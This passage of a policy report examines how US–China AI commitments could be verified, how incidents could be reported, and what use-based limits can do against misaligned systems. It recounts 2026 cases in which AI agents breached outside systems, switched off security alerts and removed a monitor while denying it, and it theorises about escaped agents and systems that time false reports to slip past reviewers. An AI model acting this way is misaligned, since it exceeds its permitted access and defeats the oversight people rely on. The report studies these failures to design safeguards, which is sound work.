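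Harack and colleagues also consider delaying disclosure until the secrets are no longer sensitive, perhaps until after a war. This is easier for armed forces to accept, but it fails Nitze's test because the evidence arrives too late to prevent anything. Delayed disclosure could still influence people who expect the record to be opened one day.

To check the nuclear clause through delayed disclosure, each warning centre could keep a sealed record of how its officers handled every alarm, and each government could send the other a daily hash of these records. Sending a hash even on days without alarms would hide how many alarms there had been. After an agreed number of years, or by mutual consent after a crisis, the governments would open selected records to see whether officers had checked a second source and whether anyone had ever rejected the machine's advice. The records would not rule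 out a second, secret system. A centre could also falsify a record before sealing it, but it would have to do so the same day, without knowing which records the governments would later open.

### How much a clean result is worth

A check that finds nothing may mean that the other side is complying or that the check is poor. A simple calculation separates the two. It needs three numbers, which in practice would be rough estimates:

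- *p*, the probability of cheating before the check;
- *d*, the probability that one check catches a government that is cheating;
- *m*, the probability that it raises a mistaken alarm about one that is not.

The probability of cheating after one alarm is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*m*]

and after *n* independent clean results it is

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)ⁿ]

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the other government is cheating, and a check detects 30 per cent of cheating but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of governments that comply. In 1,000 such situations, 200 governments cheat and 800 comply. The check raises an alarm for 60 that cheat and 40 that comply, so an alarm means a 60 per cent chance of cheating. About 34 governments that cheat and 619 that comply would pass five checks in a row, so after five clean results the chance of cheating falls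 to about 5 per cent.

The next table applies the same starting probability to three commitments. The detection and false-alarm rates are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| | Staying out of power and water control systems | Making DNA sellers screen orders | Keeping software from deciding on a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check | The victim searches its own networks each year | One test order | One review of the available intelligence |
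| Cheating it catches | 30% | 70% | 2% |
| False alarms | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of cheating after one alarm | 60% | 64% | 33% |
| After one clean result | 16% | 8% | 19.8% |
| After five clean results | 5% | 0.1% | 19.2% |

**Control systems.** Five years of clean searches would provide real reassurance only if the searches were independent. If every search uses the same tool and the intruder knows how to hide from it, five clean results give little more reassurance than one, and the probability stays near 16 per cent. Defenders should therefore change their tools and search teams. An honest government has a 23 per cent chance of facing at least one false alarm in five years, perhaps because investigators mistake a criminal for a spy, so one alarm should not end the agreement.

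A test order to a DNA seller catches more than twice as much cheating as a network search, but an alarm from it is only slightly stronger evidence of cheating, because even a seller in a well-regulated country will sometimes make a mistake. Repeating the test is cheap, and two independent alarms in a row raise the probability of cheating to 92 per cent. The tests have to go to different sellers with different screening software, or the second result may only repeat the first mistake.

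**Nuclear launch.** A clean result is almost no evidence of compliance. Lowering the probability of a breach from 20 per cent to 5 would take about 154 independent clean results, and no government has that many independent checks. Any confidence in compliance therefore has to come mainly from the initial estimate of that probability. Neither country's leaders seem to want software to make this decision, so 2 per cent may be a fairer estimate than 20, and the check would barely change that figure either. Observed exercises and sealed records might improve the detection rate somewhat. Until then, the danger from an alarm outweighs the benefit of a clean result. Even starting from 20 per cent, an alarm leaves a two-in-three chance that the accused government has done nothing wrong, so a rival that automated its own launch decisions in response would probably be reacting to a breach that never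 happened.

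## How to handle an incident or a suspected breach

Officials often have to act on an alarm before they know what caused it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly stated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode that September. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, according to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026).

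If troops had boarded the ship, Beijing would have had to judge whether the boarding was a mistake or the start of a war, with no agreed way to ask.

### From detection to a decision

After something goes wrong, the two governments have to go through six steps:

1. Detect the event.
2. Decide whether to notify the other government.
3. Tell an accident from an attack.
4. Attribute the event, which means establishing who carried it out.
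5. Respond.
6. Restore the commitment or end it.

Finding out who caused an incident can take months. But Baptista and Chen report that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it. The two governments therefore have to notify each other of an incident before anyone knows the cause.

A government that has caused an accident will be tempted to say nothing. It gains by reporting only if

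*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the other side will discover the accident and take it for an attack, *L* is the damage that would follow, and *C* is the cost of admitting the accident. Officials who expect nobody to notice will put *p* near zero and stay silent. Some of them will be wrong, so the two governments should agree in advance on what they must report.

### What is known about the US–China channel

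In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty, and the United States kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent later said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats.

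*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification.

As of 17 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments had not said publicly which incidents warrant an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has announced a duty to reply. Huxiu reports that China had not named an office to take the calls, and that the governments had not settled whether each would decide alone what counts as a serious threat.

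Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. That wording suits a closed model on a company's own servers, but it is unclear whose model it is when a gang in Brazil alters a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in Canada.

An AI error that sends warships towards each other could fall under either this channel or the planned military memorandum on crisis communication, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). One duty office in each country should receive messages under both arrangements, because officials may otherwise lose time deciding whom to call.

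### What made earlier lines work

| Arrangement | What prompts a message | Who handles it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision | Operators on duty day and night | Leaders used it in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents and warnings | Mainly the hotline | Little public evidence of use for accidents |
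| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | The two navies | Fewer dangerous encounters, by most accounts |
| US–China leaders' and defence lines, since 1998 | A leader's or an officer's decision | Offices that may need political permission to answer | China declined calls in 1999 and 2023 |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The hotline that followed used teleprinters instead of telephones, so neither leader could mishear the other or had to answer on the spot. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. His message gave Soviet commanders who could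 see the aircraft an explanation for them.

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best model for a reporting rule. The two countries promised to notify each other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. The duty also covered unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, and it applied even if the cause was still unknown.

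The United States and the Soviet Union each decided for themselves whether an event was dangerous enough to report to the other. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. The story reached the press, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger. A rule that lets the government embarrassed by an event decide whether to report it will miss cases like this one.

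Before 1972, American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. An agreement that year on incidents at sea banned specific acts, such as aiming guns at a passing ship to simulate an attack. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met about once a year to review them. The meetings continued even after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. They got little publicity, and the officers who attended had a personal interest in the result because their own ships were at risk.

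The hotlines between the United States and China have worked less well. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for nearly a week. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. American officials often say this happens because Chinese officers cannot speak until party leaders have settled on a position. Beijing also seems to worry that a dependable line would make American patrols near its coast safer, and therefore more frequent.

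Contact has worked when someone arranged it in time. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, learned that Beijing feared an American attack and called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that none was coming.

New equipment would not stop Chinese officers from needing permission to reply, but the two governments could agree on standard messages that a duty officer may send without asking anyone, such as "We have received your question and are checking." Washington and Moscow have exchanged arms control notices in fixed formats since 1988, through offices that are always open.

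### A threshold for notice

An AI version of the 1971 rule could read:

1. A government will notify the other of an unintended incident that involves, or may involve, an AI system operated from its territory or by anyone working for it, if the incident:
   - affects the other country's nuclear command or missile-warning systems;
   - sends armed forces towards the other country's forces, ships or aircraft;
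   - gets into or disrupts the other country's electricity, water, hospitals or payments;
   - leaves a system active on any network in the other country that its operators cannot stop; or
   - helps someone who is trying to make a biological or chemical weapon.
2. For nuclear and military incidents, it will send the notice within 15 minutes of its duty office learning of them. For others it has 24 hours. It will not wait to establish the cause.
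3. Either government may ask about an event of these kinds that it cannot explain. The other will acknowledge the question within the same limits, and answer it within six hours for nuclear and military incidents and seven days for others.
4. A notice is not an admission of fault and need not reveal what the system was for.
5. Each government will require companies on its territory to report such incidents to it immediately.

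The false report about the Chinese ship would have met this threshold once forces set out, although the Pentagon would have hated to send the notice. Before they left, an American officer could have used paragraph 3 to ask about the cargo.

The word "unintended" leaves out spying that goes as planned, because no government would report it. But an attacker could also send a notice falsely calling a deliberate attack an accident. A notice should therefore include help that an attacker would not want to give, such as the addresses of the computers involved and instructions for stopping the system.

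#### An escaped agent

If an unreleased AI agent escaped during testing at an American laboratory and installed itself on a Chinese port company's computers, and the laboratory could not shut it down, the United States would have to notify China within 24 hours. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

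Washington would want to conceal how capable the model is and which software flaw it used, particularly if American spies use the same flaw. The laboratory would worry about its reputation. Beijing would want to hide that nobody at the port had noticed the agent, and perhaps that the navy also uses those computers. A useful notice can leave out most of these secrets, because defenders need to know how to recognise and remove the agent, not how well it scores on tests. The flaw is harder to keep secret, since the port has to repair it to keep the agent out.

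If the laboratory had stopped the agent before it reached any listed system, the United States would not have to report the escape. Reporting every such escape could make the serious ones easy to miss, so technical staff could review the minor ones at regular meetings, as the navies did.

#### A private attack with a published model

If a gang rents servers in China and uses an altered open-weight model to lock the files of several American hospitals, the Chinese government may not know about it. The first message would therefore probably be a question from the United States under paragraph 3. The duty depends on where the people and servers are, not on which country's developer published the model.

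China would want to hide any ties between the gang and its security services, as well as how closely it can watch rented servers. The United States would want to hide how it traced the gang, especially if from inside Chinese networks. It could send the servers' addresses and the attack times without explaining how it got them.

According to Brown, Bessent told Axios that Chinese open models are 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones and come "without guardrails". If Washington used each incident report as an argument against Chinese models, Beijing would have reason to answer as little as possible. The two sides should keep the messages confidential and leave arguments about releasing models to the AI dialogue.

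#### A suspected state attack

During a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese missile-warning radar fails for 20 minutes, and technicians find malicious software on its computers. The United States may have ordered the attack, an American spying tool may have spread further than intended, or a third country may have left false clues.

China would want to hide which radar failed and how much it can still see, because an attacker could use both facts. The United States would want to hide any access it has to Chinese military networks, even if it did not cause this failure. China could ask about "interference with a warning system" without naming the radar, and the United States would have 15 minutes to acknowledge the question.

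A denial alone would prove little, since a guilty government would send one too. Washington could make its denial more believable by doing something an attacker would avoid, such as turning back bombers or delaying an exercise. China still would not know who had attacked the radar, but it would have less reason to fear that missiles were about to follow.

### Choosing a response to a breach

| Response | Evidence it needs | Where it fits | Main danger |
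|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | A reasonable suspicion | Unclear cases and possible accidents | The other government ignores it |
| Publicity | Enough to convince outsiders | A breach that continues after a protest | It exposes sources, and leaders find it harder to back down |
| Sanctions | A strong case against named people or agencies | Deliberate breaches for gain | They outlast the dispute |
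| Suspending part of the agreement | A strong case | Benefits that the offender values | Both sides lose a safeguard |
| Answering in kind | Near certainty | A few visible, limited acts | A mistaken or growing exchange of attacks |

Private protest is usually the right first step. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union took complaints about their arms control treaties to a confidential commission. When the Americans objected that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against missiles, the activity stopped. Quiet talks were less effective over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

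Publicity and sanctions put more pressure on the offender, as China's 2015 pledge on commercial hacking showed. But both require evidence that intelligence agencies may refuse to release. A government can sometimes avoid this problem by publishing technical details that private companies can confirm independently.

#### When answering in kind is dangerous

The threat of retaliation in kind helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War. It worked because soldiers could quickly tell who had used gas, and because the victim could hurt the attacker without putting itself in much more danger.

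Neither condition holds for a promise to keep software from launching nuclear weapons. Suppose an automated launch system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake. If one country has such a system, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 years is about 2 per cent. If its rival installs one in response, the chance rises to about 4 per cent, and the rival's cities are among the likely targets. The rival would do better to protect its submarines and communications, so that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack and would not need to rush a decision to launch.

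**Attacks on nuclear command** are just as poorly suited to retaliation in kind, because disabling the other side's warning systems would leave both governments afraid of losing their weapons.

Threatening to retaliate against electricity systems and hospitals may deter a government that expects to be identified. Carrying out the threat would harm civilians who had no part in the breach, and if investigators had blamed the wrong country, the retaliation would be the first real attack by either country on the other. Refusing to help the other country pursue its criminals would be no better, because it would mainly benefit the criminals.

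Responding to a breach in kind is more likely to stabilise promises whose benefits are easy to withhold and restore. If one government refuses to let the other place test orders with its DNA sellers, or keeps foreign observers out of an exercise, the other can refuse the same access until the first relents. Neither refusal hurts anyone directly or has to happen within minutes. It is less clear whether responding in kind would work for a rule on human approval for ordinary weapons. Each army could reasonably threaten to drop the rule if the other did, and that threat might keep both to it, but in a war it would be hard to prove who had dropped it first.

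Before a government suspends any part of the agreement, it should give the other government a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to explain or repair the damage. If it then goes ahead, it should name the paragraph it is suspending, the act that would restore it and a date for review. A government that wants to leave the whole agreement should give six months' notice. The incident channel and the nuclear clause should stay in force throughout, because both countries need them most when trust is low.

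## What limits on use can do about misaligned systems

Protests, sanctions and suspended access can change what a government does. They have no effect on an AI system that pursues aims its developers never intended, and the government that answers for the system may be as surprised as its rival. The case against relying on use-based commitments for this problem has three steps:

1. A promise about use binds the people who decide what to do with AI.
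2. A misaligned system causes harm that none of those people chose.
3. Everyone can therefore keep the promise while the harm happens anyway.

This argument is strong against promises about the purposes AI is used for. Suppose two governments promise not to order AI-enabled attacks on each other's power grids, and then an AI agent that one of them sent to collect public data breaks into the other's grid on its own. Neither government has broken its promise, because no official ordered an attack. A clause based on effects would cover the break-in, but only once it caused damage.

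The argument is weaker against rules that reserve a decision for a person.

### Where a limit on use helps

A model with no connection to missile launchers cannot fire them, whether the problem is a harmful goal, a programming error or a forged message. Nobody has to diagnose the problem first, which is a great advantage while researchers have no reliable way to identify a model's goals. But a commitment to keep AI away from launchers protects against these failures only if the systems are actually separated. If the launch computers share a network with an AI agent that can break into other machines, the commitment alone will not stop the agent from reaching them.

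Requiring a person to approve a decision also helps, though less against a misaligned system than against a faulty one. Suppose one situation in ten is confusing, and officers accept 80 per cent of false reports in confusing situations and 5 per cent in clear ones. A faulty system makes its mistakes at random, so officers accept 12.5 per cent of them. A misaligned system trying to get its reports accepted could save the false ones for confusing situations, where officers would accept 80 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has reported a military system that behaves this way. A second source of information that the system cannot influence would help against both kinds of system.

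Reserving decisions for people also gives researchers time to look for better ways to shape and test a model's aims. Until they find them, a hidden fault does less harm in a model that drafts reports than in one that controls weapons. That time shrinks as institutions hand more decisions to AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A promise not to attack the other country's grid does not restrict what grid operators let AI do at home. Each government would have to set that limit itself, for example by requiring a person to approve any command that cuts power to a district.

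Promises about how a model is used cannot change the model itself. Its aims, including any that nobody wanted, come from training, and keeping it out of nuclear command does not change its weights. Other copies with the same aims can keep running in banks, ministries and laboratories, where nobody has restricted them.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

Several of OpenAI's agents caused trouble in 2026 while doing work the company had given them. In the first widely reported case, its models hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. OpenAI called this the first known autonomous cyberattack by an AI and later found several similar incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

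The Australian breach had the largest political effect. An agent working on a health research task entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that its models were not authorised to access Australian government websites in the ways they did. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed that month.

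The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, twelve weeks later, and said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised the company's response.

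In September OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

In two further cases, from early October, agents weakened the company's own safeguards. One agent, working on a repair, stretched an earlier instruction about not sending messages and switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program to a new system, then told the user it had not. ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company did not count either incident among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring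 System* (2026).

| Incident | Work the company had assigned | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Hack of Hugging Face | Internal testing | A test network with no route to the outside |
| Medicare portal, June | Health research during training and evaluation | Access only to websites a person had approved |
| Alerts switched off, October | A software repair | Alert settings that only a person can change |
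| Monitor removed, October | Moving a program | The same lock, and a check that does not rely on the agent's own report |

#### Why the Lima and Shenzhen wording does not apply

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and these incidents involved no weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as AsiaOne quotes Bessent, covers "military decisions" and "major military actions". A private company's health research and software repairs are neither, even when an agent ends up inside a foreign government's computers.

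Extending Bessent's formula to civilian work would not help much. The formula requires only that a human be involved, and people were involved in all these cases. They designed the tests, assigned the research and asked for the repair. But they did not approve the step that caused the trouble, because they did not know the agent would take it.

Xi's remark in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control describes the problem better, because an agent that enters a foreign ministry's files without permission is not under control. But the remark does not specify what a laboratory should do differently.

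The stricter clauses proposed for infrastructure and private users would also not have covered the Australian case if it had happened between the United States and China. OpenAI was working for itself, not for a government, and the victim could not send a notice about an intrusion it did not know about. The duty to report incidents would probably not cover a statistics portal either, if it listed only electricity, water, hospitals and payments. Adding government networks to the list would easily close that gap.

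#### Whether the agents were misaligned

These incidents may not be misalignment. OpenAI suggests that the October behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents pushed too hard to finish their task, but admits it has no satisfying explanation. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the idea of rogue AI but accepts that the systems pose risks. The false denial is the hardest part to explain as over-persistence, though an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

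A misaligned agent may pursue the right goal by forbidden means, or it may have a goal of its own. Engineers need to know which, because the repairs differ. The distinction matters little to someone drafting a commitment on use, because both kinds of agent cause harm that no person chose.

Australia responded with measures aimed at developers. It plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a rapid review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Such duties apply whatever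 task the developer has set, so they cover harm done during permitted work. Australia will struggle to enforce them against a foreign laboratory that does no business there. The United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are, could each impose them at home.

### AI research as a restricted use

AI research is the only use of AI where a limit could affect a future system's aims. If agents write the training code, choose the data and judge the results, a flaw in today's model could pass into the next one without any person noticing. Agents that weaken monitoring, as some did in October, would make such a flaw harder to catch.

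It is also one of the hardest uses to restrict, because it is hidden and valuable. Inspectors who monitored a data centre's chips might see that a large training run was under way, but not whether a person had understood and approved it.

#### How far the work is automated

People worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out that most tests of it use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. Their own project gives agents long, messy assignments, and in its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor et al. conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

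That result is only partly reassuring. The study dates from July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly. A research paper is also a demanding standard. Much of a laboratory's work is writing code and running experiments that a computer can score, and agents could take over much of it without ever writing a paper a reviewer would accept. In the October incidents, OpenAI's agents were already maintaining software inside the company and had enough access to disable its alarms.

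Neither country would have to shut down a fully automated laboratory to promise human supervision, but both would have to restrict agents that companies already use. This is a reason to act soon, because companies, like armed forces, will probably be less willing to give up a method once their plans depend on it.

#### What a promise of supervision would require

A promise that "humans will supervise AI research" would fail for lack of people. If a laboratory's agents made 10,000 changes to its code each day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 833 hours, or 104 people working full days. The company would hire fewer reviewers and they would approve changes without reading them. A workable commitment has to pick out a few decisions that matter most. It could read:

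1. Each government will require developers on its territory that train models above an agreed amount of computing to have a named person approve each of these steps: starting a large training run, changing a model's training goals, giving AI agents wider access, and changing any system that monitors them.
2. Developers will set up their computers so that no AI agent can take these steps by itself.
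3. The person who approves a step will have time to refuse, and will see evidence that the agents involved did not select or write.
4. Developers will keep records of these approvals where agents cannot alter them, and will let inspectors from their own government read them.
5. Developers will report breaches to their own government, and the two governments will exchange summaries twice a year.

Paragraph 2 provides most of the protection. A written rule against weakening monitoring might not have stopped the agents in October, because both considered the safeguards and then decided that their instructions allowed the change. A lock does not depend on how an agent interprets its instructions, but it can still fail if the agent finds a way around it, so developers would have to attack their own locks regularly.

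The list in paragraph 1 also makes compliance easier. Waiting a day for approval hardly delays a large training run, which lasts weeks. Reviewing every line of code would slow a laboratory far more, and each government would suspect the other of letting its companies skip the review. The computing threshold exempts small developers, including people who modify published models, but they are the least likely to train a system stronger than any existing one.

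Paragraph 4 is the weak point in an agreement between rivals. Neither government would let the other's officials read a leading laboratory's research records, so each would have to trust the other's inspections without seeing them. Occasional staff interviews and sealed records that both sides agreed to open later would add some evidence. A secret government project would be even harder to detect. The promise would therefore depend mainly on each country's own interest in keeping control of its laboratories, and it would be fragile if either country believed it was about to fall behind.

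### Whether to regulate uses or models

A rule on supervising research restricts a use of AI, but its purpose is to influence what developers build. People who study AI policy disagree about whether governments should concentrate on how AI is used or on what developers build.

#### The case for looking at the context

In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people use it. A fraudulent email can read just like an honest one, and the harm comes from the link or attachment, which the model has no access to. They concluded that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

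That essay was mostly about misuse. A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the approach to accidents and loss of control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a "normal" technology, as even electricity and the internet are, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They argue that people keep control by deciding how much access to give a system, and would normally trust it with important tasks only after it had proved reliable in less important ones. Kapoor and colleagues now favour a broad set of defences, of which aligning the model is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping models scarce.

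The Australian breach fits this view quite well. Without internet access, the same model would not have breached Medicare, and a portal with stronger security would have kept out both the agent and human intruders.

#### The case for limiting the models

Others hold that only limits on building or deploying the strongest systems can prevent a loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a model's aims develop through training and developers cannot specify them, so a system far more capable than people would probably pursue goals that nobody intended, and people could not stop it. They call for an international halt. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called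 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.

Critics' best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the context in which a system is used protects people only while the system stays confined to it. OpenAI controlled the whole setting in which its models worked, and the models still got into other organisations' computers. A good record on small tasks is also limited evidence about large ones, since a model can behave differently when the stakes or the deadline change. Resilience helps a society recover from a blackout or a stolen database, but it is much less useful against a system that people cannot switch off, because recovery may be impossible.

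#### The best reply from the other side

Narayanan and Kapoor's position also has a strong defence. A limit on building future models does nothing about those already in circulation. A ban on superintelligence would have permitted every model in the 2026 incidents, because they all fell well short of it. A halt would also need every capable country to join and some way to detect hidden training, while hospitals and power companies can improve their defences without a treaty. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. They also note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its leaders' belief that institutions will hardly matter once superintelligence arrives.

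#### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides differ mainly in whether they expect AI systems to fail visibly and on a small scale before becoming able to do anything irreversible. If systems do fail this way, people can tighten access after each failure, and rules about the contexts in which systems are used may be enough. If a system could become strong enough to defeat its controls before anyone noticed a serious problem, the only safe time to act would be before building it.

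The failures of 2026 eventually became visible, and the known damage was small. But twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told Australia about the June breach, and in October the agents weakened the tools that would reveal the next failure. The delay and the weakened tools make it risky to count on early warning, though they do not show that a catastrophe is close.

A government can act before it knows whether the prediction is right, because the measures cover different failures. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions limits the damage from any faulty system. Limits on access and stronger defences for hospitals reduce the harm from agents and published models already in use. Only a limit on training or deployment can prevent a dangerous new system from being built or from reaching places where it could do harm, and the governments would have to negotiate that limit separately.

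Both camps could support a rule on supervising AI research, one because it controls what agents can access and the other because it slows the step they fear most. They would still disagree about how long the rule would last. Once agents produce research that the person approving it cannot follow, that person can only refuse everything or trust the agents, and a company racing its competitors will be strongly tempted to trust them.
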